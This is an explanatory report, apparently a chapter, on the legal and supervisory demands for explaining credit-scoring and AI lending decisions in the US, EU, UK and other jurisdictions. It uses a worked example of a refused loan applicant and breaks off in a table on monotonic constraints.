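California's rules on automated decisions would give Ana little. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, including lending, must give notice beforehand and explain the technology's logic on request. However, the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan. A sole trader borrowing for a business might get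 more from the rules, because the federal law protects only personal and household finance.

### European Union: the logic behind the result

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about the significance and consequences of those decisions for them. The right is certain only for decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. For years this left a gap when one company calculated a credit score and another used it, because the lender could say it hadn't calculated the score and the scoring company could say it hadn't refused the loan.

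The EU's Court of Justice closed most of that gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which described its method only in broad terms and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes this as a broad reading of "solely automated". Under this reading, an applicant can demand an explanation from the company that knows how the score was calculated.

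The court addressed what an explanation must contain on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and years of litigation followed.

The judges held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the customer couldn't understand the result from either.

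The objection to giving customers a complete explanation applies only when they can't understand it. Ana's lender could send her the eight-row table of predictions, and with a sentence of guidance she could find her own row and compare it with the others. The equivalent table for thirty factors would be useless to her.

The court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges didn't use the term. It would suit Ana well, because a change in either of her two main factors would have reversed the refusal. But the court didn't make this form of explanation compulsory.

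The judgment should also discourage an approach that some national courts had accepted. Górski cites rulings in Amsterdam and Austria under which a company had to disclose only the weight of each factor across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual, because income might carry half the weight overall while credit history decided that person's case. With general weights alone, a company would find it hard to explain how it used one person's data to reach one result.

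### Trade secrets

Companies often resist these requests, arguing that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Górski collects cases from several EU countries in which people asked for full source code or the exact formula behind a score. The courts generally concluded that customers don't need to be able to recalculate the score. They let companies withhold code and exact parameters as long as they disclosed information such as the types of data and the main factors.

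In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that national law can't decide this in advance, as Austrian law had done by excluding access, as a general rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

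A lender can therefore keep its formula from Ana, but it can't decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid. Secrecy and explanation also conflict less than companies tend to suggest, because a concise explanation of one refusal reveals little about a model with hundreds of trees, and the court has ruled that the full formula doesn't count as an explanation anyway. The conflict hardly arises in the US, because Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons, with no exception for trade secrets, but doesn't require them to disclose weights or formulas.

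### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws add rights of their own.

| Right | When it applies | What the customer can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The logic, significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the decision |
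| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, have legal or similarly serious effects, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national law of each member state. Its most important difference from the GDPR is that it covers decisions that involve automated processing, even if they aren't solely automated (middle column of the table). If a loan officer at Ana's lender really weighed the model's output against other evidence, the decision might fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, but the directive would still apply. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. A lender that refuses an application must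 also tell the consumer that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

Górski argues that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover credit scoring, even though the Act classes the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The article's third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski reads the directive as providing it.

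That argument works for an ordinary personal loan, but the directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. If a bank employee refused a home buyer's application and a model's score was one of several considerations, the buyer might have no right to an explanation under either the directive or the GDPR. The third paragraph would then not displace Article 86. The article should also apply to life and health insurance, because the Act treats AI that prices those policies for individuals as high-risk. It wouldn't help Ana with her blocked card, because the Act excludes fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit scoring.

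Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would delay the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter, so the right would start before the definition it depends on. A mortgage lender would be unwise to use that mismatch as a reason to withhold an explanation, since preparing one costs much less than a dispute over whether it was owed.

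### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and customers can still ask for meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules in February 2026, the law banned such decisions if they had significant effects, with a few exceptions. A lender can now generally automate a refusal as long as it gives the customer information about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These rules apply unless a human had a meaningful part in the decision, and clicking "confirm" on every refusal wouldn't count.

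UK courts may take account of EU judgments made after Brexit, including *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but don't have to follow them. A British lender therefore can't be sure whether a court would demand as much detail as the EU's judges did. An older rule in the Consumer Credit Act 1974 is clearer but requires less. A lender that refuses someone credit because of information from a credit reference agency must say so and identify the agency.

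### Two letters to Ana

The first letter would fail in both the US and the EU.

> Thank you for your application. We are unable to offer you a loan. We use an automated system that considers a wide range of information, and your application did not reach the score we require.

The second should pass in both, as far as the explanation goes.

> We have refused your application for a loan. The main reasons are:
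>
> 1. Your debts are high compared with your income.
> 2. Your credit record shows two missed payments.
>
> An automated system estimated your risk of default at 26%, and we refuse applications above 15%. Your estimated risk would have been 10% without the missed payments, or 12% without the high debt ratio, and we would have accepted you in either case. Your short credit history also raised the estimate slightly, but we would have refused you even without it.
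>
> The record of missed payments came from the credit bureau named below. If it is wrong, you can dispute it with the bureau. You can also ask one of our staff to explain this assessment, tell us anything you think we should take into account, and ask us to review the decision.

In the US, the dividing line is Regulation B's rule that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score does not sufficiently explain a refusal, though the lender may mention the score. The first letter's last sentence closely resembles one in the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), and the letter is roughly that form without the reasons for the refusal.

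The second letter goes well beyond the US minimum. Its two reasons would satisfy ECOA, and the paragraph about the credit bureau covers part of what the FCRA requires. A real US letter would also need the standard notice about discrimination, the remaining FCRA disclosures and, if the lender used a credit score, the score and its key factors. The comparison with 10% and 12% addresses the EU Court of Justice's requirement for an intelligible account of how the lender used Ana's data. The closing offer of an explanation and a review reflects the Consumer Credit Directive.

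The first letter would still be inadequate in the EU if the lender attached a formula, for the reason the judges gave in 2025. It would also be inadequate in the US if the lender ticked a box marked "income insufficient for amount requested". Ana's lender looked at her debts relative to her income, so a reason about income alone would lead her to ask for a pay rise when paying down a credit card might have been enough.

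The second letter is accurate only if its figures match what the model did, which the lender would have to check.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski argues more broadly that even an accurate technical explanation isn't what a customer needs. The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to explain a ruling with reasons based on the facts and the law, not by describing which neurons fired or what she was thinking about during the hearing. Górski argues that technical methods such as Shapley values give customers something closer to a description of the neurons than to a judge's reasons.

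Polish judges who rely on an expert witness can't justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion, even though they rarely disagree with the expert. Górski thinks a bank relying on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

The justification Górski wants would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument the customer can challenge. Ana's might run as follows. The law allows the lender to lend only to people who are likely to repay. Under its policy, an estimated risk above 15% is too high. Among its past borrowers, people with both high debts and missed payments defaulted far more often than people with only one of the two, and Ana has both.

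Górski finds support for this in the directive's wording, which requires the lender to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. In Górski's view, the right to an explanation without a justification is a "regulatory fiction" that lets firms comply formally without telling customers anything they can use.

The evidence that technical explanations fail is real but indirect. Górski draws partly on earlier studies with colleagues, in which lawyers struggled to understand an unfamiliar display that highlighted the words in a text that had influenced a model. Those studies didn't test whether loan applicants could understand a letter. A plain sentence about missed payments is also a technical explanation, in the sense that it describes what the model used, and most people could follow it. Górski doesn't discuss *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court had already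 rejected raw formulas, the kind of explanation the paper can most easily criticize.

The best reply to Górski is that a convincing justification can still hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose the model had refused Ana mainly because of her postcode. Every sentence of the justification above could still be true, and she would never learn about the postcode. A judge's stated reasons are a better safeguard, because a higher court can check whether the law and the facts support the ruling, whatever the judge's private motives. A lender has far more discretion. Because no law entitles Ana to a loan, a lender could find a respectable argument for refusing a great many people, so a sound argument for refusing her doesn't prove that it treated her lawfully.

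This is why the "discovery" that Górski wants to move away from customers matters to them. The US commentary requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, and the EU's judges required an explanation of the principles actually applied. Górski suggests that a large language model could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, constrained by a layer of logical rules. That might produce better letters, but the lender would still have to check each one against the model used for the decision, because better writing would make a false reason harder to spot.

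Górski is right that an accurate list of factors doesn't explain why they should count. An applicant refused because of her profession may agree that the lender recorded it correctly and still want to know why it should matter. US law doesn't require the lender to tell her. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, so she has a legal standard for judging the lender's answer. The lender should first tell her truthfully that her profession counted, and then justify using it.

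## What supervisors expect inside the firm

The letter to Ana can be accurate only if someone at the lender understands the model well enough to check the reasons in the letter. Supervisors have asked for that understanding for years. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries on model risk management, the procedures a financial firm uses to document, test, approve and monitor its models. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but many included requirements that a firm would struggle to meet with a model it didn't understand.

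### Explainability by other names

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, is one example. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covered models of every kind, from loan scoring to capital planning, and remained in place for fifteen years.

Under SR 11-7, developers were to document a model's design, theory and logic, and explain its methods and their limitations in detail. Published research and sound industry practice should generally support the theory. Ana's lender would have needed to explain why a high debt ratio combined with missed payments is so much worse than either alone. One possible reason is that borrowers with both may have no money left for an emergency such as a car repair. Without a reason like this, the jump to 22%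 might be a coincidence in the data.

In the bulletin that introduced the guidance, the OCC (2011) divided validation into three parts. Validators judge whether the model's design and assumptions make sense (its conceptual soundness). They monitor whether it keeps working as conditions change. They also compare its predictions with what happened ("outcomes analysis" in the guidance).

Outcomes analysis requires little explanation of the model, since a validator can count defaults without knowing how it works. But the validator can't check predictions this way for applicants the lender refuses. Ana's lender turns away everyone who has both high debts and missed payments, so it can't learn from its new loans whether 22% or 26% of those people would have defaulted. For refused applicants, who most need reasons, the validator therefore has to rely more on examining the model's logic.

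SR 11-7's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a quick approval lacks the right incentives, one who has never worked with boosted trees may lack competence, and one whose reports managers ignore lacks influence. The guidance also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. For example, a sales team might complain about a model that refuses too many applicants but not about one that accepts too many.

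Many guidelines also say that the board and senior managers should understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them. SR 11-7 called for clear reports because decision makers and modellers often have different backgrounds. The explanation this requires is closer to level 2 than to level 4 on the French scale.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Switzerland's FINMA looked at explainability in greater depth where a firm had to justify decisions to people such as clients, employees or auditors. It considered what drove the results and how the AI application behaved under different conditions.

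Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that these guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. A model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings stricter demands, including demands to explain the model. But this seems sensible, because people are less likely to notice errors in a model they can't follow.

### What the US changed in 2026

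On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks the two agencies supervised, with simpler steps for small ones | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Status | Guidance containing "supervisory expectations" | Guidance that sets no enforceable standards |
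| Conceptual soundness | Research and industry practice should generally support the theory | For some models, other assessments may be more practical than evaluating the theory |
| Independence | Challenge is stronger when separate from development | Challengers need sufficient independence, but rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Boards | Board and senior management oversight is part of the system | Not mentioned |
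| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

Under the new guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, the agencies can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner can act if a bank makes unsafe loans because nobody understood its model.

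SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but banks had good reason to treat it as more than that. An opinion article in American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. According to the article, examiners will probably keep asking questions under SR 26-2. If they do, a bank that stopped documenting its models would be taking a risk.

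The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if its models are unusually widespread or complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A small bank that uses boosted trees to approve loans nationwide through an app would be an obvious candidate.

### Theory, or a second opinion

The most important change for explainability is in how a bank can show that a model is conceptually sound. The agencies now accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating a model's theoretical construction. They don't define interpretability measures, but the phrase presumably includes post hoc methods such as Shapley values, even though these are mainly needed for models that aren't interpretable in the sense used here.

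The change suits machine learning because a boosted model finds patterns without starting from a theory of why people default. Requiring published research for each pattern would rule out many useful models or encourage developers to invent a theory afterwards.

Benchmarking means comparing the model with another one. Ana's lender could compare its model with the scorecard that multiplies the odds of default for each factor. The results for applicants with two or three factors are as follows.

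| Factors present | Lender's model | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| D + H | 10% | 9.9% |
| M + H | 12% | 12.3% |
| D + M | 22% | 18.8% |
| D + M + H (Ana) | 26% | 22.7% |

The two models differ by more than half a percentage point only when high debt and missed payments occur together, so a validator knows where to look. The difference doesn't change any decision, because both models put the last two groups above 15%. Benchmarking is therefore a good way to find the parts of a model that need explaining. It is a poor substitute for the explanation, though, because it can't show which model is right about those groups, and two models that learned from the same flawed records could agree closely and both be wrong.

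### Whose losses count as material

SR 26-2 ties the rigour of oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. The bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, weak data and the number of critical assumptions.

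A model can be material because of the size of the portfolio it covers or because of its purpose, so a model covering a small portfolio may still need close oversight. If a bank considers a model immaterial on both counts, it may need to do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes in its use.

Materiality in this sense measures how much a model matters to the bank. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, while SR 26-2 refers to "adverse financial consequences". Suppose a bank with $500 billion in loans uses Ana's model for a $50 million line of small loans, and the model wrongly refuses a thousand people. The bank loses only a little interest. The model might still be rated fairly high because its purpose is to manage credit risk, but neither exposure nor purpose directly measures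 the harm to those thousand people.

The gap also exists outside the United States. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the existing guidelines didn't explicitly cover firms' responsibility towards the customers their models affect. A bank that used materiality alone to decide how much to explain would therefore need a separate rating for harm to customers.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) complained that the agencies had excluded AI from their rules just as banks were building it into lending. The agencies had promised to ask for information on AI governance but gave no date.

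This criticism goes too far, since the guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including the boosted models that score many loans. Oddly, though, the guidance covers a boosted model that estimates Ana's risk but excludes a large language model that reads her application and recommends a refusal, even though the language model is harder to explain.

Despite the exclusion, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026).

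The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence" in the framework, but the term covers everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers other AI systems.

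The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars. The last column gives examples of questions an examiner might ask if Ana's lender used an AI agent to process applications.

| Pillar | Subject | Possible question about the lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can it refuse an application, or only recommend a refusal? |
| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is unfit for purpose | What would a wrong refusal cost Ana and the bank? |
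| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does a loan officer review refusals before the bank sends them? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which executive answers for its refusals? |
| Resilience | Detecting and recovering from failures while the bank keeps operating | Can staff take over if the agent fails? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Do tests show that officers catch its mistakes? |

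Explainability comes under the second pillar. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it among the factors a bank may use to classify a system, along with the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, the effect on customers, and the system's autonomy. Several of these factors resemble the stakes in the ACPR's approach, and they count Ana's losses in the rating more directly than the April guidance does.

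The OCC suggests that banks may classify systems by their potential consequences, how much human oversight they have and how much authority the bank gives them, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The simple agent might also be easy to explain, so a bank can't assume that a transparent system is low-risk, especially if it acts before anyone reads the explanation.

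The framework creates no obligations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Most banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it describes what their examiners may ask.

### The complaint about unexplained refusals

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group mainly objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, questioned how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal. A week earlier,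 Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework's section on compliance warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and adds that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Those obligations include giving Ana the principal reasons for a refusal, so the guarantee that Better Markets wants already largely exists. But the framework doesn't require examiners to check whether a bank can meet that duty. This is a real weakness now that the CFPB is cutting back its enforcement. The OCC could fix it by telling examiners to trace the stated reasons for some refusals back to the model.

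Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, objected that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The framework mentions them mostly as people who "may" assign responsibilities and receive information. Basil also found it inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require a separate risk appetite (a statement of how much risk the bank will accept). Yet the governance section describes boards setting a risk appetite for AI. The two passages are compatible if a separate appetite is optional, but an examiner could reasonably wonder whether the OCC prefers that banks have one.

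### Canada, the UK, Japan and the insurance supervisors

Canada will have a broader standard when the new version of OSFI's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative systems. The current version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, while the new one will also cover insurers and foreign branches, according to a summary on Mondaq. The new version does not prohibit any particular type of model.

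Under E-23, the firm should think about explainability before it builds the model. When the people responsible for an AI model set out why the firm needs it, they should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a black box would need alternative controls. The firm then rates the model's inherent risk, using factors that can include complexity, autonomy and the effect on customers. That rating determines how often and how thoroughly the firm reviews the model, how much it documents and who must approve it. Because the rating doesn't take controls into account, a firm can't justify a lighter review of an opaque model by promising to monitor it closely.

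During the consultation, firms asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some throughout the stages of a model's life. Firms also asked for three years to prepare, but OSFI gave them less than two.

The UK's PRA published principles for banks in May 2023 that treat a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity, so opacity directly affects the model's risk rating. The PRA also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. Japan's Financial Services Agency has had principles for model risk management since November 2021.

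According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, the July 2025 paper on AI from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where the effect on consumers or the insurer's solvency is material. The paper singles out claims decisions and disputes, which is another reason to doubt the ACPR's level 1 for customers receiving a claims payment.

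The IAIS paper offers several ways to deal with a model that is hard to explain. An insurer could use it only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model, or deploy it with tools such as Shapley values. If the risks are high or the tools are limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model. For very complex systems that can't reach the desired level of explainability, the paper recommends safeguards such as human oversight. An insurer that wants to keep its complex model will naturally prefer adding safeguards to switching to a simpler model, so a supervisor could reasonably ask it to show first why a simpler model wouldn't do.

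These texts differ a good deal in legal force.

| Text | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 (2026) | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Non-binding, and departing from it brings no criticism in itself |
| US, OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (2026) | OCC examiners | Sets no expectations for banks |
| UK, PRA principles (2023) | Banks | Supervisory expectations |
| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | All federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectations |
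| Japan, FSA principles (2021) | Financial institutions | Principles |
| IAIS paper (2025) | Insurance supervisors | International guidance |
| UAE, central bank standards (2022) | Financial institutions | Written as requirements |

A supervisor will probably raise the matter with a firm that ignores its expectations, even though they aren't law. The American promise not to criticise therefore makes a practical difference. The rules on capital set the firmest requirements for understanding a model.

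### Models that calculate capital

The Basel standards are international rules on bank capital that become binding when a country adopts them. They let a bank use its own models to calculate part of the capital it must hold, if its supervisor approves the models. For credit risk, the bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and a formula set by regulators turns the estimates into a capital requirement. The supervisor can refuse to approve a model that the bank can't explain.

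Supervisors have good reason to be strict, because a bank that underestimates default risk can hold less capital. That tends to increase its return to shareholders, so the bank has little incentive to look for such errors. In 2001, when the Basel Committee first proposed letting banks use internal ratings for credit risk, it warned that a black box that bank staff didn't understand well would give no confidence in the results. The rules make the board and senior management responsible for understanding what a model's results mean and where they are limited. They also require documentation, sound assumptions and good predictive power.

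Some AI models could fail these tests even though they predict well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Dutch report on the requirement that estimates be "plausible and intuitive". An AI model's estimate can be unintuitive and still be the better one. For example, a model might find that borrowers with one missed payment default less often than borrowers with none. The reason might be that the bank calls everyone who misses a payment and helps them reschedule. If so, the estimate is right only as long as the calls continue. The validator needs an explanation to discover this, because a test of past accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

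Basel III, the later revision of the standards, also limits the damage from models that are wrong. It removed the most advanced modelling options for some types of risk and introduced an output floor. Once the floor is fully in force, the risk-weighted assets on which a bank's capital requirement is based must be at least 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

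A floor works whether or not anyone can explain the model, but it only catches errors that take the bank's total below it. A floor below $80 billion would not catch a model that wrongly reduced the total from $95 billion to $80 billion. The floor therefore limits how far an unexplained error can lower the total, but validators still have to find the error. Machine learning is rare in capital models, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

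### Vendor models the bank can't see into

A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, training data or method, because the vendor treats them as trade secrets. Authorities disagree about what the bank should do in that case.

SR 26-2 says the usual principles apply to a vendor's model. The bank should understand the model, including its design and the data behind it, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and keep comparing its results with real outcomes. SR 11-7 had accepted that banks might need to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. Japan's principles accept that validation may have to use the best information available. OSFI expects firms to rate an external model's risk on a standalone basis.

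The United Arab Emirates has the strictest requirement. Under its central bank's standards, a firm that doesn't fully understand a third-party model must not consider it fit for purpose. Read literally, this would exclude almost any product built on a deep neural network, since even the developers may not fully understand it. The rule would also be hard to meet in the UK, where most firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey didn't claim deep knowledge of the systems they had bought.

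The rule does give banks more bargaining power with vendors than a softer one would. Vendors have little reason to reveal their methods to a bank that will buy the product anyway. A bank that can't lawfully use what it doesn't understand has a much stronger argument for demanding documents, and so do its competitors. But the rule would work better if "fully" meant "well enough for the intended use." A bank needs to know far more about a model used to refuse loans than about one used to sort mail.

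If Ana's lender had bought its model as a sealed product, it could still use sensitivity analysis to recover the entire table of predictions. It would submit eight invented applicants, one for each combination of factors. By resubmitting the same eight every month, it would also notice if the vendor changed any of the predictions. With thirty factors, it could test only a tiny share of the combinations. In either case, it would not learn whose loan records the vendor had used to train the model. In the EU, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI partly addresses this lack of information with a standard form for what they share.

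Even a well-tested vendor model can leave the bank unable to write Ana's letter. Benchmarking might satisfy a validator that 26% is a reasonable estimate of her risk without showing which of her details produced it. US law still requires the bank to give her the specific reasons, so the bank should confirm before signing the contract that it can get them.

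## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

A lender that builds its own model can make refusals much easier to explain by choosing a readable (interpretable) model. A black box is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, so it needs post hoc explanations. The choice limits every later explanation, because a lender can simplify a readable model for a refused applicant but can't show a validator the full logic of a model that nobody can follow.

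### Scorecards and additive models

Most scorecards use logistic regression, which had become the industry's default method by the 1990s, according to Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. It multiplies each input (x) by a weight (b) and adds up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of default:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

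Adding logarithms of odds amounts to multiplying the odds, as the earlier odds-based scorecard did for Ana.

Real inputs are rarely yes-or-no factors like Ana's, so scorecard builders sort each input into bands and give each band a number called its "weight of evidence". They divide the share of borrowers who repaid that falls in the band by the share of defaulters that does, then take the natural logarithm of the result. If 10% of the borrowers who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted had a debt ratio above 40%, that band's weight of evidence is ln(0.10/0.20), or about −0.69.

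A plain scorecard gives missed payments the same weight for everyone, so builders often divide applicants into groups and give each group its own scorecard. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, used five groups and, for example, separated people with serious past delinquencies from people with clean records.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can rise slowly at low debt ratios and steeply at high ones. It can also include a few paired terms, each of which depends on two inputs at once:

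log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested one type of readable model, the explainable boosting machine. The software builds it from small decision trees, much like a boosted model, but each tree uses only one input. It cycles through the inputs up to ten thousand times, then adds together all the trees for each input to produce a single curve that the lender can print. A paired term, which combines two inputs, becomes a grid of colours or numbers. A model with ten inputs and two paired terms would fit on twelve charts.

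### One paired term in Ana's model

A purely additive model, which only sums the separate effects in percentage points, puts Ana exactly at the 15% limit and approves her.

In the full model, having both high debt and missed payments adds 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The lender can therefore add a paired term worth 8 points for anyone who has both. Ana's risk becomes 23%, and the lender refuses her. The three versions differ only for applicants with more than one factor.

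| Factors present | Separate effects only | With one paired term | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D + M | 14% | 22% | 22% |
| D + H | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| M + H | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| D + M + H (Ana) | 15% | 23% | 26% |

With the paired term, all eight decisions match those of the full model. The 3 points still missing from Ana's estimate come from three small effects: 1 point for high debt with a short history, 1 for missed payments with a short history, and 1 for having all three factors. The lender could add those as well, but they wouldn't change any decision.

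The model is still short enough to state in full. It starts at 4% and adds 4 points for a high debt ratio, 6 for missed payments, 1 for a short credit history, and another 8 if the applicant has both high debt and missed payments. If Ana's missed payments turned out to be the bank's mistake, a loan officer could subtract the 6 and the 8 by hand and see that her risk was 9%.

This example is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. Real additive models usually add log-odds. On that scale, the scorecard's estimate for Ana is about 23% without any paired term, and she would be refused. A paired term that multiplies her odds by 1.22 would raise the estimate to about 26%, almost exactly the full model's figure.

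Paired terms can also matter much less than they do here. Schwartz and colleagues added up to nine of them to a model of loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and improved its F1 score (a measure of how well it picks out defaulters) by at most 0.4%. One term also made little financial sense because it assigned a higher default risk to people with high incomes and small loans than to people with low incomes and large loans. A validator can spot such a pattern on a chart and ask the developers to remove the term. The same pattern could be spread over hundreds of trees in a boosted model.

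Even a readable paired term leaves some room for argument, because an effect can be divided between single and paired terms in more than one way. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns of this problem. Ana's lender could start at 2% instead of 4%, add 8 points for high debt and 10 for missed payments, then add 2 points for applicants with both or neither and subtract 2 for those with only one. Every prediction would stay the same, but high debt would appear to add 8 points instead of 4. A lender should choose one convention for dividing effects before it tells anyone how much a factor counted.

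### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint allows predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, a lender might require that predicted risk never fall when missed payments rise and all other inputs stay the same. Boosted-tree software can enforce this as it builds each tree by rejecting branches that would break the rule and limiting the values at the ends of the remaining branches.

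In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much such constraints reduce predictive performance on five public datasets, using three common boosting programs. Koklev constrained an input only when economic reasoning and earlier research made the direction clear, and left the others unconstrained. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

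| Dataset | Records | Inputs constrained | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
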